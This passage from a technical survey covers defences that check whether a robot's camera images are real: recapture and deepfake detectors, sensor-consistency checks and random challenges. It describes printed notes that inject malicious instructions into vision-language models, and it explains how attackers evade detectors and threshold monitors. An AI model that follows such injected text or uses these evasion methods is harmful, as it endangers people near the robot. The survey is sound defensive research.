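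*Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to recognise recaptured images, so that a dating app could stop people from forwarding photographs of another phone's screen. The network starts with filters that emphasise edges, where moiré and softening are easiest to see. In a test with 225 original photos and 225 recaptured ones, it wrongly flagged four originals (1.78%) and missed two recaptures (0.89%).

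The misses came from high-quality OLED screens viewed almost straight on, in rooms about as bright as the screen. An attacker can choose all of these conditions. The false alarms came from LED and fluorescent lighting, reflective surfaces, motion blur and shallow focus, which are common in the places where robots work. The network also took 450 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 85 on a graphics processor. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds, so the robot could check only every fourteenth frame with the ordinary processor and every third with the graphics processor.

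Blurring the recaptured images and changing their contrast lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3%. This was a mild test, because a serious attacker could try many screens against a copy of the detector and keep the one that works best. Sood and colleagues also took their training and test images from the same collection and report no test with unfamiliar screens or cameras.

*Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (Mehta, Sagar and Kumari, 2024) shows that a detector can be much less accurate when the equipment is unfamiliar. Using three public collections of photographs, the study found that its detector was right for 94.5 to 99.8% of images when trained and tested on the same collection. When it was trained on two collections and tested on the third, accuracy was about 81 to 82% in two cases and 57% in the other, where guessing would give about 50%.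 In the 57% case, the training collections had used four screens and the test collection 129. A robot maker can train a detector on images from the robot's own camera, but can't know which screen an attacker will use.

#### Flicker from the room's lamps

Lamps on mains electricity flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 or 120 times a second. The mains frequency drifts slightly over time, and a video can carry a trace of this drift. Comparing the trace with a record of the mains frequency can help confirm the time and place of the recording. This might expose a replayed video, but Hatami and colleagues say the method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is too long for a robot that is about to move.

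The camera can produce false signs of lamp flicker. Automatic exposure and video compression change the brightness slightly from frame to frame, and *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026) shows that these changes produce false signals at every multiple of the frame rate. Lamps flicker at 100 or 120 Hz, which are multiples of 25 and 30, so at these two very common frame rates the test can find lamp flicker that isn't there.

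### Generated and edited video

Detectors of generated video look for statistical traces that a generator leaves in single frames or in the changes between them. Most are neural networks trained on examples of real and fake video, so the forgeries they recognise depend largely on which examples were chosen.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 clips from seven recent generators. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated clip a higher score than a random real one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best detector reached 69.7%. When set so that its two error rates were equal, it wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real clips and missed 35.9% of the generated ones. Another detector, which had scored 94.3%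 on a different set of face forgeries, scored 49.8% on these clips. Human volunteers recognised 52.6% of the generated clips.

Retraining on newer examples helped in some cases. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single generator and tested it on other types of scene from all seven generators. Training on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its average AUROC from 76.0% to 82.3%. Its AUROC reached at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 70% on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Training on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered the average to 72.3%. A robot maker couldn't have known in advance which training set would work.

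*Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) reports much better results for a detector trained on generated video, with an average AUROC of 97.6%. In a separate test with seven generators, the detector classified 98.2% of real clips correctly, so it falsely flagged nearly one in 50. That test included Kling 1.5, a much earlier version of the generator that Shykula and colleagues used. Together, the two studies suggest that detectors can work well on forgeries similar to their training examples, but that new generators can quickly make those examples out of date.

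Neither study used video from robots. The *DF26* clips are also entirely generated, whereas a forger may change only one object in a robot's real video, as in RoboSpoof, leaving most of each frame genuine.

An attacker can also remove many of a generator's traces by playing the false video on a screen in front of the camera. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested detectors of face forgeries on videos filmed from screens, and the best had an average AUROC of 84.5%. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested detectors on still images recaptured from a screen or print. Some specialised detectors found fewer than 1% of the generated images, while the best detector, built on a general image model, was right about 72% of the time. Filming a screen adds traces of the screen, so a robot has a better chance of detecting the forgery if it looks for those as well as for signs of generation.

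Attackers may not need a copy of a detector to defeat it. Many detectors are built on the same image model, often CLIP. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) describes how an attacker can mislead these detectors by using the shared model to adjust a forged image. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives limited protection if the model it is built on is public.

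### Patches and written commands

An adversarial patch is a real object in a real scene, so it leaves no trace of editing or recapture, and a detector has to look for its effect on the model instead. Yin and Zhang (2026) explain this effect in *VLAGuard* through the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next movement. Their patches shift weight away from the gripper and the target object, so a detector could look for a small area that suddenly receives an unusually large share.

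Yin and Zhang instead retrained the robot's model, because they consider cleaning each image before use too slow for real-time control. They trained its visual component to keep its attention on the parts of the scene that matter for the task, even with a patch in view. Over 2,000 trials with real robots, the average success rate under patch attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4%. They assume the attacker knows both the model and the defence, a more demanding condition than in most tests of forgery detectors. The robot still failed in about a third of trials under attack, and this kind of training doesn't alert the operator to the patch.

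Written commands are easier to search for because text-recognition software can read them. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for smart glasses, whose wearers may ask a model whether the path ahead is safe. The filter finds all the text in an image, and a language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter then blurs any text that scores above 0.7.

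The researchers put up printed notes indoors, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses, and tested 12 vision-language models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the models, for the three tasks closest to what a robot does.

| What the note tried to do | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a hazard such as stairs | 49% | 8% |
| Give a wrong direction | 37% | 3% |
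| Stop the model from describing the scene | 34% | 4% |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. With Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, all the notes about hazards worked without the filter and 15% worked with it. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the filter blurs harmless text. That rate matters for robots because many legitimate signs are instructions, such as "Do not enter" or "Keep this door closed". They also didn't test notes written to get a low score from the filter. The language model that scores the text reads the attacker's words, so a note might mislead it too.

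They ran a preliminary test of a second defence inside the model. It compares the model's internal representation of the original image with that of the filtered one and weakens the parts that differ most. On the two models they tried, it reduced wrong directions to exactly the same rates as the filter alone. It also needs the filtered image, so it can't respond to text the filter missed.

### What a false-alarm rate means for a running camera

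A robot checks far more images than the researchers in these studies did. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine frames would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, or about 1,920 at the 1.78% rate that Sood and colleagues measured.

Combining frames can reduce this number greatly. Suppose the robot takes the frames in groups of ten and raises an alarm only if the detector flags at least five of them. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a false alarm occurs in about 2.4 of every 100 million groups, or once in roughly 3,800 hours. Even a detector that catches only 80% of false frames would flag at least five out of ten in 99.4% of groups during an attack. Waiting for ten frames adds a delay of a third of a second.

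The errors are rarely independent, though. Two frames taken 33 milliseconds apart show nearly the same scene under the same lamps, so a reflection that triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger it in the next. If a robot averages the detector's scores over *n* frames, and the errors in any two frames have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.9, a full second of video is worth about 1.1 frames. More video hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Misses are correlated too, since a screen that fools the detector in one frame will usually fool it in the next.

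In the worst case, the cause of a false alarm lasts for hours, such as a newly polished floor or a flickering lamp. It then makes more sense to count hours than frames. Suppose that a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours and catches 99% of attacks, and that an attack occurs in one hour out of 10,000. Over 10,000 hours, it will on average raise 0.99 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

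0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

so an operator who investigates a hundred alarms can expect to find one attack. Catching every attack would barely change this result, because the false alarms come from the 9,999 ordinary hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one hour out of 10,000.

Adding a second test whose errors have different causes can achieve this. If two detectors with the error rates above err independently, requiring both to raise an alarm increases the share of correct alarms from 1% to about 50%. This only works if both can detect the same attack, and image tests often can't. A sensor-noise test can't detect that a camera is filming a screen, and a recapture test has no screen to find when someone injects generated video directly into the feed.

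## Comparing the image with other sensors and the robot's motion

A forged image with no detectable trace of forgery may still conflict with the robot's other measurements. When a robot turns left, everything in its camera's view should move to the right, and a recording from another day won't match the timing or amount of that movement. Akowuah and Kong of Syracuse University call this kind of relation a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the system obeys the laws of physics. A consistency check tests whether the image fits such a relation.

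### Predicting the image and adding up the errors

Most consistency checks follow the same steps:

1. The robot takes a measurement that the attacker doesn't control, such as its turning rate from a gyroscope.
2. It uses this measurement to predict something about the next image, such as how far the view should shift.
3. It measures the same thing in the image it receives. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual, *r*.
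4. It adds up the residuals over time and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

The robot can't raise an alarm at the first unusual residual, because vibration and blur cause some in normal operation. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total *S* instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*r*ₜ| − *b*)

The allowance *b* is slightly larger than the average error in normal operation. Ordinary errors therefore tend to shrink the total, while an error that stays above *b* increases it with every frame. The total can't fall below zero. If it could, an hour of accurate images would build up a large negative total, and an attack could continue undetected while its errors cancelled this out.

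Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels turns at 30 degrees a second and takes 30 frames a second. It turns one degree between frames, so the centre of the image should shift by

600 × tan(1°) ≈ 10.5 pixels

If an attacker has frozen the feed, the measured shift is zero and the residual is 10.5 pixels. The table shows how long detection takes at each of three thresholds, with an allowance of 1 pixel. It also includes a subtler false feed and a harmless disturbance, in which a rough patch of floor causes errors of 4 pixels in ten consecutive frames.

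| Threshold | Frozen feed | Feed that is wrong by 2 pixels a frame | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | alarm after 1 frame | alarm after 6 frames (0.2 seconds) | false alarm |
| 20 pixels | alarm after 3 frames (0.1 seconds) | alarm after 21 frames (0.7 seconds) | false alarm |
| 50 pixels | alarm after 6 frames (0.2 seconds) | alarm after 51 frames (1.7 seconds) | no alarm |

For a constant residual *r* whose size is larger than *b*, the detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by (|*r*| − *b*), so doubling the threshold doubles the delay. If the errors in different frames are independent, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, so raising it is worth the longer delay. But a rough floor causes errors in several consecutive frames, and the designer has to set the threshold high enough that the longest harmless run of errors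 doesn't trigger an alarm.

An attacker who knows the rule can stay below the threshold indefinitely. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on drones and cars, works out the most damaging way to do this. The attacker's first false reading brings the total up to the threshold, and every later one has an error of exactly *b*, which keeps the total where it is. In the example, *b* is 1 pixel a frame, so the false view can drift from the true direction by almost 3 degrees a second, or about 29 degrees in ten seconds, without an alarm. A second check against something fixed, such as a marker on the wall, would limit this drift.

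### What movement reveals

When a robot is at rest, the predicted shift is zero, which matches a frozen image, so the residual is zero and the test can't detect the freeze. The camera on the office corridor's wall always has this problem. Designers can have a robot make deliberate random movements so that there is a predicted shift to check the image against.

Turning a camera in place exposes a frozen feed or an old recording, but not a large photograph fixed to the wall. When a camera only turns, the shift in the image doesn't depend on how far away things are, so the photograph shifts just as the real scene would. To expose the photograph, the camera has to change its position.

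Suppose the same camera moves sideways at 0.5 metres a second. It travels *d* = 1/60 of a metre between frames, and a point at distance *Z* shifts by

*F* × *d* / *Z*

where *F* is the focal length in pixels. A point 2 metres away shifts by 5 pixels, and a point 4 metres away shifts by 2.5 pixels. In a flat photograph facing the camera, both points shift by the same amount, whatever the distance to the photograph. If the robot uses the missing 2.5 pixels as its residual, with an allowance of 1 pixel and a threshold of 20, it raises an alarm after 14 frames, or just under half a second.

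This calculation assumes that the robot has information, such as a map of the building, showing that one point should be twice as far away as the other. Without that information, equal shifts could also come from a real blank wall.

A check that computes one shift for the whole picture can miss a small forgery. The motion detector that Peri and Wool tested had this problem because their traffic-sign patches were too small to change its result noticeably. The robot can divide the picture into blocks and keep a separate total for each, but every block adds another chance of a false alarm. If each block raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, a hundred independent blocks together raise one every 10 hours.

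The prediction also has to come from something other than the camera. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack on drones that hold their position by watching how the ground moves between frames. The attacker projects a pattern and slowly moves it. The drone's software registers this as drift, and the drone flies in the opposite direction to correct it. These drones used the camera to measure their own movement, so that measurement couldn't be used to check the camera's images. An accelerometer might help, but it measures changes in speed, and a slow, steady false drift involves almost none.

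### Motion sensors and motor commands

Detection rates depend heavily on how much of the data the attacker controls. In 2026, Shen and colleagues found that none of their four detectors caught more than 13% of complete forgeries, in which all the joint readings were false. Quinonez and colleagues had much better results against an attacker who couldn't falsify every sensor.

Their method starts with the known equations of motion for a type of vehicle. For a car with steering angle *δ* and speed *v*, the equations are

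*β* = arctan(*l*ᵣ × tan *δ* / (*l*ᵣ + *l*_f))

turning rate = (*v* / *l*ᵣ) × sin *β*

where *l*ᵣ and *l*_f are the distances from the car's centre of gravity to its rear and front axles. The car can therefore predict its turning rate from its speed and steering without a gyroscope. For a model car with both distances at 15 centimetres, a speed of 1 metre a second and a steering angle of 10 degrees give about 34 degrees a second. That would shift the image from the camera in the earlier example by nearly 12 pixels a frame.

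Quinonez and colleagues drove or flew each vehicle, recorded its commands and sensor readings, and used these records to estimate the unknown values in the equations. During operation, the software predicts each sensor's next reading and applies the cumulative-sum rule to the residuals.

In one experiment, a physical model car followed a line on the floor while a malicious program fed it a false camera picture. The program sent this picture more often than the camera sent its own, so the false picture replaced the genuine ones. The line suddenly seemed to have moved by half a metre and the car steered away from it, but the detector raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The jump was easy to detect because a car can't move half a metre sideways between two frames. A line that moved gradually would have been harder to detect.

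On a drone, the method detected false gyroscope readings with a probability close to 1 and a false-alarm rate below 2%. The team compared it with the method in *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018), which had detected several kinds of attack on eleven vehicles. The older method had a false-alarm rate of around 40% when it caught nearly all the attacks on the drone. Its equations are linear and simpler, so they predict a drone's movements less accurately. It also adds up errors only within a fixed period, then resets to zero, so it can miss a weak attack whose errors are split between periods.

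The difference was greater against an attacker who stays just below the detection threshold. Twenty seconds of false altitude readings made the drone crash with the older method, but with the new one it moved only slightly from its altitude and returned when the attack ended. This test is more useful than the detection rate because it measures how much harm an undetected attack can do.

Unusual conditions can still cause false alarms. In simulation, a gust of wind moved the drone in ways its motor commands didn't explain, and the detector raised false alarms until Quinonez and colleagues added a wind sensor to the model. Ground robots have similar problems. In a rising lift, the motion sensor registers movement but the camera shows still walls. If a bus passes close in front of a stationary robot, nearly the whole picture moves.

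The method used only about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and 2.3% of the model car's, partly because it compares a few numbers instead of whole images. Measuring how far an image has shifted takes additional computation, but many robots already measure this to navigate.

### Overlapping cameras and a visible arm

Two cameras that see the same area can check each other without any movement. If they sit side by side at a distance *B*, a point appears in their two images with an offset of

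*F* × *B* / *Z*

With cameras 10 centimetres apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, the offset is 30 pixels for a point 2 metres away and 15 pixels for one 4 metres away. A photograph hanging half a metre in front of both cameras gives an offset of 120 pixels at every point on it.

The same geometry exposes an edit to a single feed. If an attacker erases a person from one camera's images, the person still appears in the other's. To avoid this mismatch, the attacker has to edit both feeds and give the false content the correct offset, which is harder but possible. If each camera has its own signing key, the attack is harder still, because breaking into one camera doesn't let the attacker sign images for the other.

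Small errors matter more at a distance. If the measured offset is wrong by one pixel, the computed distance is wrong by about

*Z*² / (*F* × *B*)

The stereo pair's depth error is 7 centimetres at 2 metres and 27 centimetres at 4 metres. Mounting the cameras farther apart improves accuracy and makes it harder to cover both with one photograph, but their views overlap less.

A robot can check an overhead camera's image against the position of its own arm. It uses the angle of each joint and the length of each arm segment to calculate where the gripper is and which pixel it should appear at. If the gripper is 1.5 metres below the camera and moves 10 centimetres sideways, it should move 40 pixels in the image. For an arm reaching 80 centimetres, an error of 0.1 degrees in the base joint's angle shifts the calculated gripper position by only 1.4 millimetres, or about half a pixel. The robot can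 therefore detect quite small differences between the gripper's expected and observed positions if someone has measured the camera's position carefully.

A recording of another job fails this test as soon as the arm moves differently from the recording. But the test covers only the arm. RoboSpoof edited the video to make objects look harmless, and an edit like that passes the test if it leaves the arm unchanged. The gripper can provide some evidence about the object. If the image shows a cup 8 centimetres wide, the fingers should stop when they are 8 centimetres apart. That evidence comes only after the robot has touched the object, which is too late if the robot wasn't supposed to touch it.

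### Depth sensors and lidar

Depth measurements test the picture against the distance of what stands in front of the camera. A person 1.7 metres tall who fills 204 pixels of the image should be

600 × 1.7 / 204 = 5 metres

away. If a depth sensor measures 40 centimetres, the camera is probably facing a picture of a person. The robot has to compare the measured depth with what the image implies, because a flat surface alone proves nothing. Robots often face real walls, doors and notices.

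A signing camera can record depth data with the picture and sign both together, as some of Sony's cameras for news photographers do. Someone checking the picture later can then tell whether the camera faced a scene with depth or a screen. For a robot, the shared signature also prevents an attacker from combining a genuine picture with depth data from another moment. The depth data doesn't reveal that someone has turned a genuine camera towards the wrong corridor, because the picture and depth data still match, but a comparison with a stored map might.

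Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light and works over much longer ranges than most depth cameras. For drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends comparing camera and lidar data and rejecting corrupted images before they reach the flight controller.

Many self-driving systems already combine cameras and lidar (sensor fusion). *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety in such systems, because the systems rely mainly on lidar to locate objects. This reliance helps when a false pedestrian appears in the camera image, but lidar doesn't read signs or traffic lights. It also makes the lidar a better target, and the paper found that attacks on lidar were especially harmful.

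Sensor fusion merges measurements into one best estimate, which can hide disagreements between them. A consistency check keeps the measurements separate so that it can compare them. For cars, *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes tracking each sensor's detected objects separately and using a monitor to look for differences. These two changes greatly reduced the success of attacks.

Radar is a cheaper way to measure distance. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* that researchers had tested most camera-radar systems only in conditions without attacks. Good accuracy in those tests is weak evidence that radar would expose a false image.

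### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two measurements counts as evidence only if one attacker can't control both. By Bayes' rule, seeing them agree multiplies the odds of an attack by

P(agree | attack) / P(agree | no attack)

Suppose a camera and a second sensor agree 99% of the time when neither has been tampered with. An attacker who falsifies the camera image without knowing the second sensor's readings might match them 1% of the time, so agreement divides the odds of this attack by 99. An attacker who controls both sensors can make them agree 99% of the time, so agreement leaves the odds of that attack unchanged. Adding more sensors doesn't help if the same attacker controls those too.

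An attacker can control what a camera and a lidar both record without touching either sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which researchers computed the shape and texture of an object so that it misled software using both sensors. The attacker then only has to place the object on the road, where both sensors detect it. Computing the shape requires detailed knowledge of the car's perception software or of very similar software, which limits who can do it.

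An attacker can also pass a check without controlling both channels if the uncompromised sensor doesn't measure what the attacker has changed. Quinonez and colleagues exclude attackers who can falsify all sensors and motor signals, and add that some combination of the remaining ones must be able to reveal the false data.

#### False distances that match the camera image

Hallyburton and colleagues showed this with an attack on lidar. Their attacker has no access to the camera or the car's computer and uses a laser to add up to 200 false points to the lidar's measurements. When the attacker placed these points without regard to the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera-lidar systems tested this way. The fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

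The researchers then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the victim. A single camera measures the car's direction but not its distance, so a point at any distance in that direction fits the image. The region that fits is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which gives the frustum attack its name. In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points, but 20 false points placed 7 metres behind it made the software report the car at the false position.

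In simulations based on recorded road scenes, the team tested seven perception programs with over 75 million combinations of cars, distances and numbers of points. With every program, nearly 100% of target cars 15 to 40 metres away were open to attack, meaning that at least one combination made the program report a false object. This is not the success rate of individual attempts, but it is still a reasonable measure of the danger because only a few points were usually necessary and their exact arrangement mattered little.

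The size of a car in the image is a weak check on its distance. If a car 1.5 metres tall appears in the image to be 25 metres away, but the lidar places it at 32 metres, the two together imply that it is 1.92 metres tall. Many vans are that tall, so the robot would need to recognise the model of car to notice the error.

Checks over time didn't stop the attack either. The standard tracking program used in the test predicts a vehicle's next position and rejects measurements too far from the prediction. This is a residual test applied to each measurement separately. The researchers gradually moved the false points to imitate a car accelerating towards the victim. The program accepted eight of ten false measurements over two seconds, then predicted a collision in just over one second.

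They also rebuilt three existing defences against false lidar data, because the original code wasn't available. The first rejects an object if many laser points seem to pass through it, and 92 to 100% of frustum attacks got past it. The second gives each lidar point a confidence score based on the view from the front, and about 90% of the attacks got past it. The third checks the shadow that an object leaves in the lidar data. It let through 58 to 91% of the attacks and discarded 43 to 97% of real objects, which would make it useless on the road.

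The attack is harder to carry out on a moving car. In the physical experiments, the lidar and the attacking laser both stayed still, and keeping the laser aimed at a moving lidar remained an unsolved engineering problem. Miroslav Pajic, who leads the group at Duke University, sees little risk for ordinary drivers and much more for valuable military vehicles, according to the Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022).

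In the article, the researchers also recommend stereo cameras, pairs with overlapping views that can measure distance. Hallyburton adds that no software for comparing stereo and lidar measurements had been tested well enough. Stereo cameras also become less accurate with distance. According to the formula for stereo errors, if the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the measured distance by 0.45 metres at 15 metres, 1.8 metres at 30 metres and 7.2 metres at 60 metres. A false shift of 7 metres is therefore easy to see at 15 metres but is smaller than the error at 60. The frustum attack generally worked better on more distant cars, where stereo cameras are least accurate.

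#### Software that controls every message

Shen and colleagues' attacker controlled all the channels at once. The malicious code replaced the commands to the real arm with the attacker's own, and the attacker based the false joint readings and camera pictures on one simulated arm. A check that compared the forged position with the forged speed was therefore comparing two outputs of the same simulator. The forged joint readings were at least as close to those of a real run as two real runs were to each other.

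This is why consistency checks work better when combined with signatures. If the camera and the joint sensors each sign their own data, software on the robot's computer can't alter either undetected, so agreement between them is evidence again. The attacker then has to physically deceive or break into each sensor. A separate wall camera with its own key and network connection would also have shown that the real arm was moving incorrectly.

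The program that makes the comparison needs protection too, because malicious software can switch off its alarm. Quinonez and colleagues say that to withstand software attacks, their check would have to run in a part of the system that the attacker can't change, such as the core of the operating system. If other programs on the vehicle might be compromised, the check should also read each sensor directly and be the only program allowed to send commands to the motors.

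Feng and colleagues warn that false perception can lead to dangerous movements that a check on the meaning of the robot's plan would not detect. For example, "put the cup on the tray" is harmless as a plan, so it would pass the check even if the robot had the wrong position for the cup.

#### A false scene that moves with the robot

An attacker who controls only the camera feed can try to keep it consistent with the robot's motion by measuring that motion and rendering each false frame from the matching position. If this is done perfectly, no test that compares the image with motion will find a discrepancy. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can now also produce new sensor data, including lidar measurements, that obeys the laws of physics and gets past standard anomaly detectors.

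Drawing false frames takes time, but the test can miss the resulting delay. While the robot turns steadily at 30 degrees a second, a false image that is 50 milliseconds late still shifts by the expected 10.5 pixels a frame and passes. The delay becomes detectable when the speed changes. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to reach this speed from rest, the late image falls behind by 1.5 degrees. This adds up to about 16 pixels over four or five frames, or about 11 after subtracting the allowance, which would trigger an alarm at the earlier table's threshold of 5 pixels but not at 20.

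An attacker who can read the motor commands can start drawing each frame before the robot moves, which removes most of the delay. Editing genuine frames is easier still, because the background already moves correctly and the attacker only has to make the changed object move with it.

A depth sensor that the attacker doesn't control could still expose some of these edits. If someone edits the image to make a doll look like an apple, the depth data would show the shape of a doll. But depth data would not reveal that a plastic toy knife in the image is really a steel one of the same shape.

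## Random challenges that a false feed must answer

An attacker who can predict a robot's movements can prepare false frames to match them. A challenge-response check makes this harder. The robot makes an unpredictable change, such as a small turn of the camera or a flicker of a lamp, and looks for its effect in the image. Because the robot chooses the change at random just before making it, a recording made earlier can't contain that effect.

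Sending a nonce to a signing camera works on the same principle, but tests only the camera's electronics. A physical challenge changes the scene or the camera's view of it, so the response must come through the lens. Valente and Cárdenas (2015), in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, write that this check can expose false video even after an attacker has stolen the camera's keys, and requires no changes to the camera.

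In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue that passive checks can fail against an attacker who knows how a system behaves and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. Such an attacker can calculate what the sensors should report, but not in advance if the correct reading depends on a random number that hasn't been generated yet.

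### What twenty random bits can show

Suppose a robot carries a lamp and makes it slightly brighter or dimmer in each frame, according to a random bit. At 30 frames a second, 20 bits take 0.67 seconds. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an attacker who has to guess will be right about once in a million tries.

The change in brightness can be much smaller than the noise in a single pixel. Suppose the lamp changes the image by half a brightness level, while random noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 5 levels. Averaging *N* independent pixels reduces the noise to

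5 / √*N*

Averaging over 10,000 pixels, a patch of 100 by 100, reduces the noise to 0.05 levels, so the half-level change is 10 standard deviations and very easy to detect. The camera records only whole levels, but this does little harm here because the noise makes some pixels round up and others round down, so the average still changes.

The figure for guessing holds only if the attacker can't see the lamp and must get all 20 bits right. If the robot accepts up to two wrong bits, 211 sequences pass instead of one, and about one guess in 5,000 succeeds.

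The figure for averaging is even less reliable. Flickering room lights, automatic exposure and video compression cause errors that many pixels share. If the errors in any two pixels have a correlation of only 0.01, then 10,000 pixels are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for correlated frames. The half-level change shrinks from 10 standard deviations to one, which is too little to read a bit reliably. Software that smooths the image can erase the change, and overexposed pixels can't get brighter. The lamp also has to change between exposures, or some rows of the frame will show the old bit and some the new one.

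### A random movement in the image

A robot with a camera on its arm or head can use movement as the challenge:

1. The robot draws a random bit that stands for left or right.
2. It turns the camera half a degree in that direction and confirms the turn with its joint sensors.
3. It measures how far the image has shifted. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the centre should move by about 5 pixels.
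4. It repeats this and compares the whole series of expected shifts *d* with the measured shifts *m*.

One suitable statistic is the correlation

Σ(*d* × *m*) / √(Σ*d*² × Σ*m*²)

which is close to 1 for a live image and usually close to 0 for an unrelated recording. At four turns a second, 20 bits take 5 seconds. If the robot also varies the size of each turn, and can tell eight sizes apart, each turn carries four bits and the test takes 1.25 seconds.

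Rahman, Topkara and Carbunar (2013), in a paper also called *Seeing is Not Believing*, tested a related idea on phones. Their system, Movee, compares a phone's accelerometer readings with the movement visible in its video. Its equal error rate was 8%, meaning it can be set to reject 8% of live videos and accept 8% of false ones. *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (Rahman, Azimpourkivi and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, Vamos, which runs without involving the user.

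These systems rely on the movement of the user's hand, according to Florida International University's project page. Nobody can predict that movement exactly, but the phone doesn't choose it, so an attacker who can falsify both the video and the motion data could submit a matching pair recorded earlier. A robot that chooses its movements at random would expose the old pair, because neither the video nor the motion data would match the new movement.

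The 8% error rate is also a reason for caution about the one-in-a-million figure, which covers only guessing. A longer random sequence doesn't help much if blur, vibration or a featureless wall keeps spoiling the measurement. A robot should make fewer errors than a phone because it knows which movement it ordered and can measure its joint angles directly, but the phone results don't show how many fewer.

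In a student research project on security cameras, Janssen (2021) examined a version in which a server sends the camera a command to make a specific movement and checks that the video shows it. This requires a motorized camera. The office building's corridor camera is fixed to the wall, so the challenge has to come from something in the camera's view.

### Coded light in the pixels

Valente and Cárdenas explain why turning a light on and off at random is a weak challenge for a fixed camera. An attacker can save one frame with the light on and one with it off, then send whichever matches the light. An attacker who can see the light doesn't have to guess, so a sequence of twenty on-off states is no harder to answer than a single one.

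They therefore put a display in the camera's view and showed random text or a QR code on it. A separate computer, the only device that has to be trustworthy, chooses the text, reads it back from the video and compares the two. An attacker could freeze the first frame that shows new text and keep sending it until the text changes, so the computer changes the text every few seconds.

For plain text, the test counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct what the software read. It adds up these errors with the cumulative-sum rule described earlier for motion checks, so one badly read text doesn't trigger an alarm. For QR codes, reading a wrong code triggers an alarm immediately, while an unreadable one does so only after several failures in a row. In laboratory tests with a wireless surveillance camera, decoding took an average of 92 milliseconds for 50 characters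 and 171 milliseconds for 300. That is fast enough to check a corridor camera every few seconds, but not every frame at 30 frames a second.

Because the display occupies only part of the picture, Valente and Cárdenas also consider an attacker who cuts the current text out of the genuine video and pastes it into a false one. Everything around the live text may then be old. *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges* adds infrared and coloured lights to the possible challenges. Light that falls on the whole scene is harder to cut out and paste than a display.

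#### Finding a lamp's code in every pixel

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, hide a random code in the brightness of a room's lamps. They designed the method at Cornell University to expose edited videos of speeches and interviews. A pixel records

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*)) × *r* + *n*(*t*)

where *l* is the lamp's steady brightness, *c*(*t*) is the code, *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point in the scene, and *n*(*t*) is noise. Anyone who knows the code can estimate *r* from a series of frames:

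*r* ≈ Σ(*c*(*t*) × *y*(*t*)) / Σ*c*(*t*)²

The steady light and the noise are unrelated to the code, so they largely cancel out. Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the scene as if the coded lamp were its only light. An object pasted into the video usually appears black in this image because its pixels don't vary with the code. It also casts no shadow from the coded lamp.

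The code also works as a timestamp. The software averages the brightness of each frame and looks for the part of the code that best matches these averages, which shows when the camera recorded the video. A robot would check that the match is with the current part of the code. An old recording would match an earlier part, and a video from another building would match none of it.

Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a television interview and a public event where an audience of more than 100 didn't notice the changing light. One of their lamps was a modified LED light that cost less than $50. The timestamp survived heavy video compression and large movements in simulations, but the code images deteriorated sooner. The team analysed all the video after it was recorded, and no robot used the results in real time.

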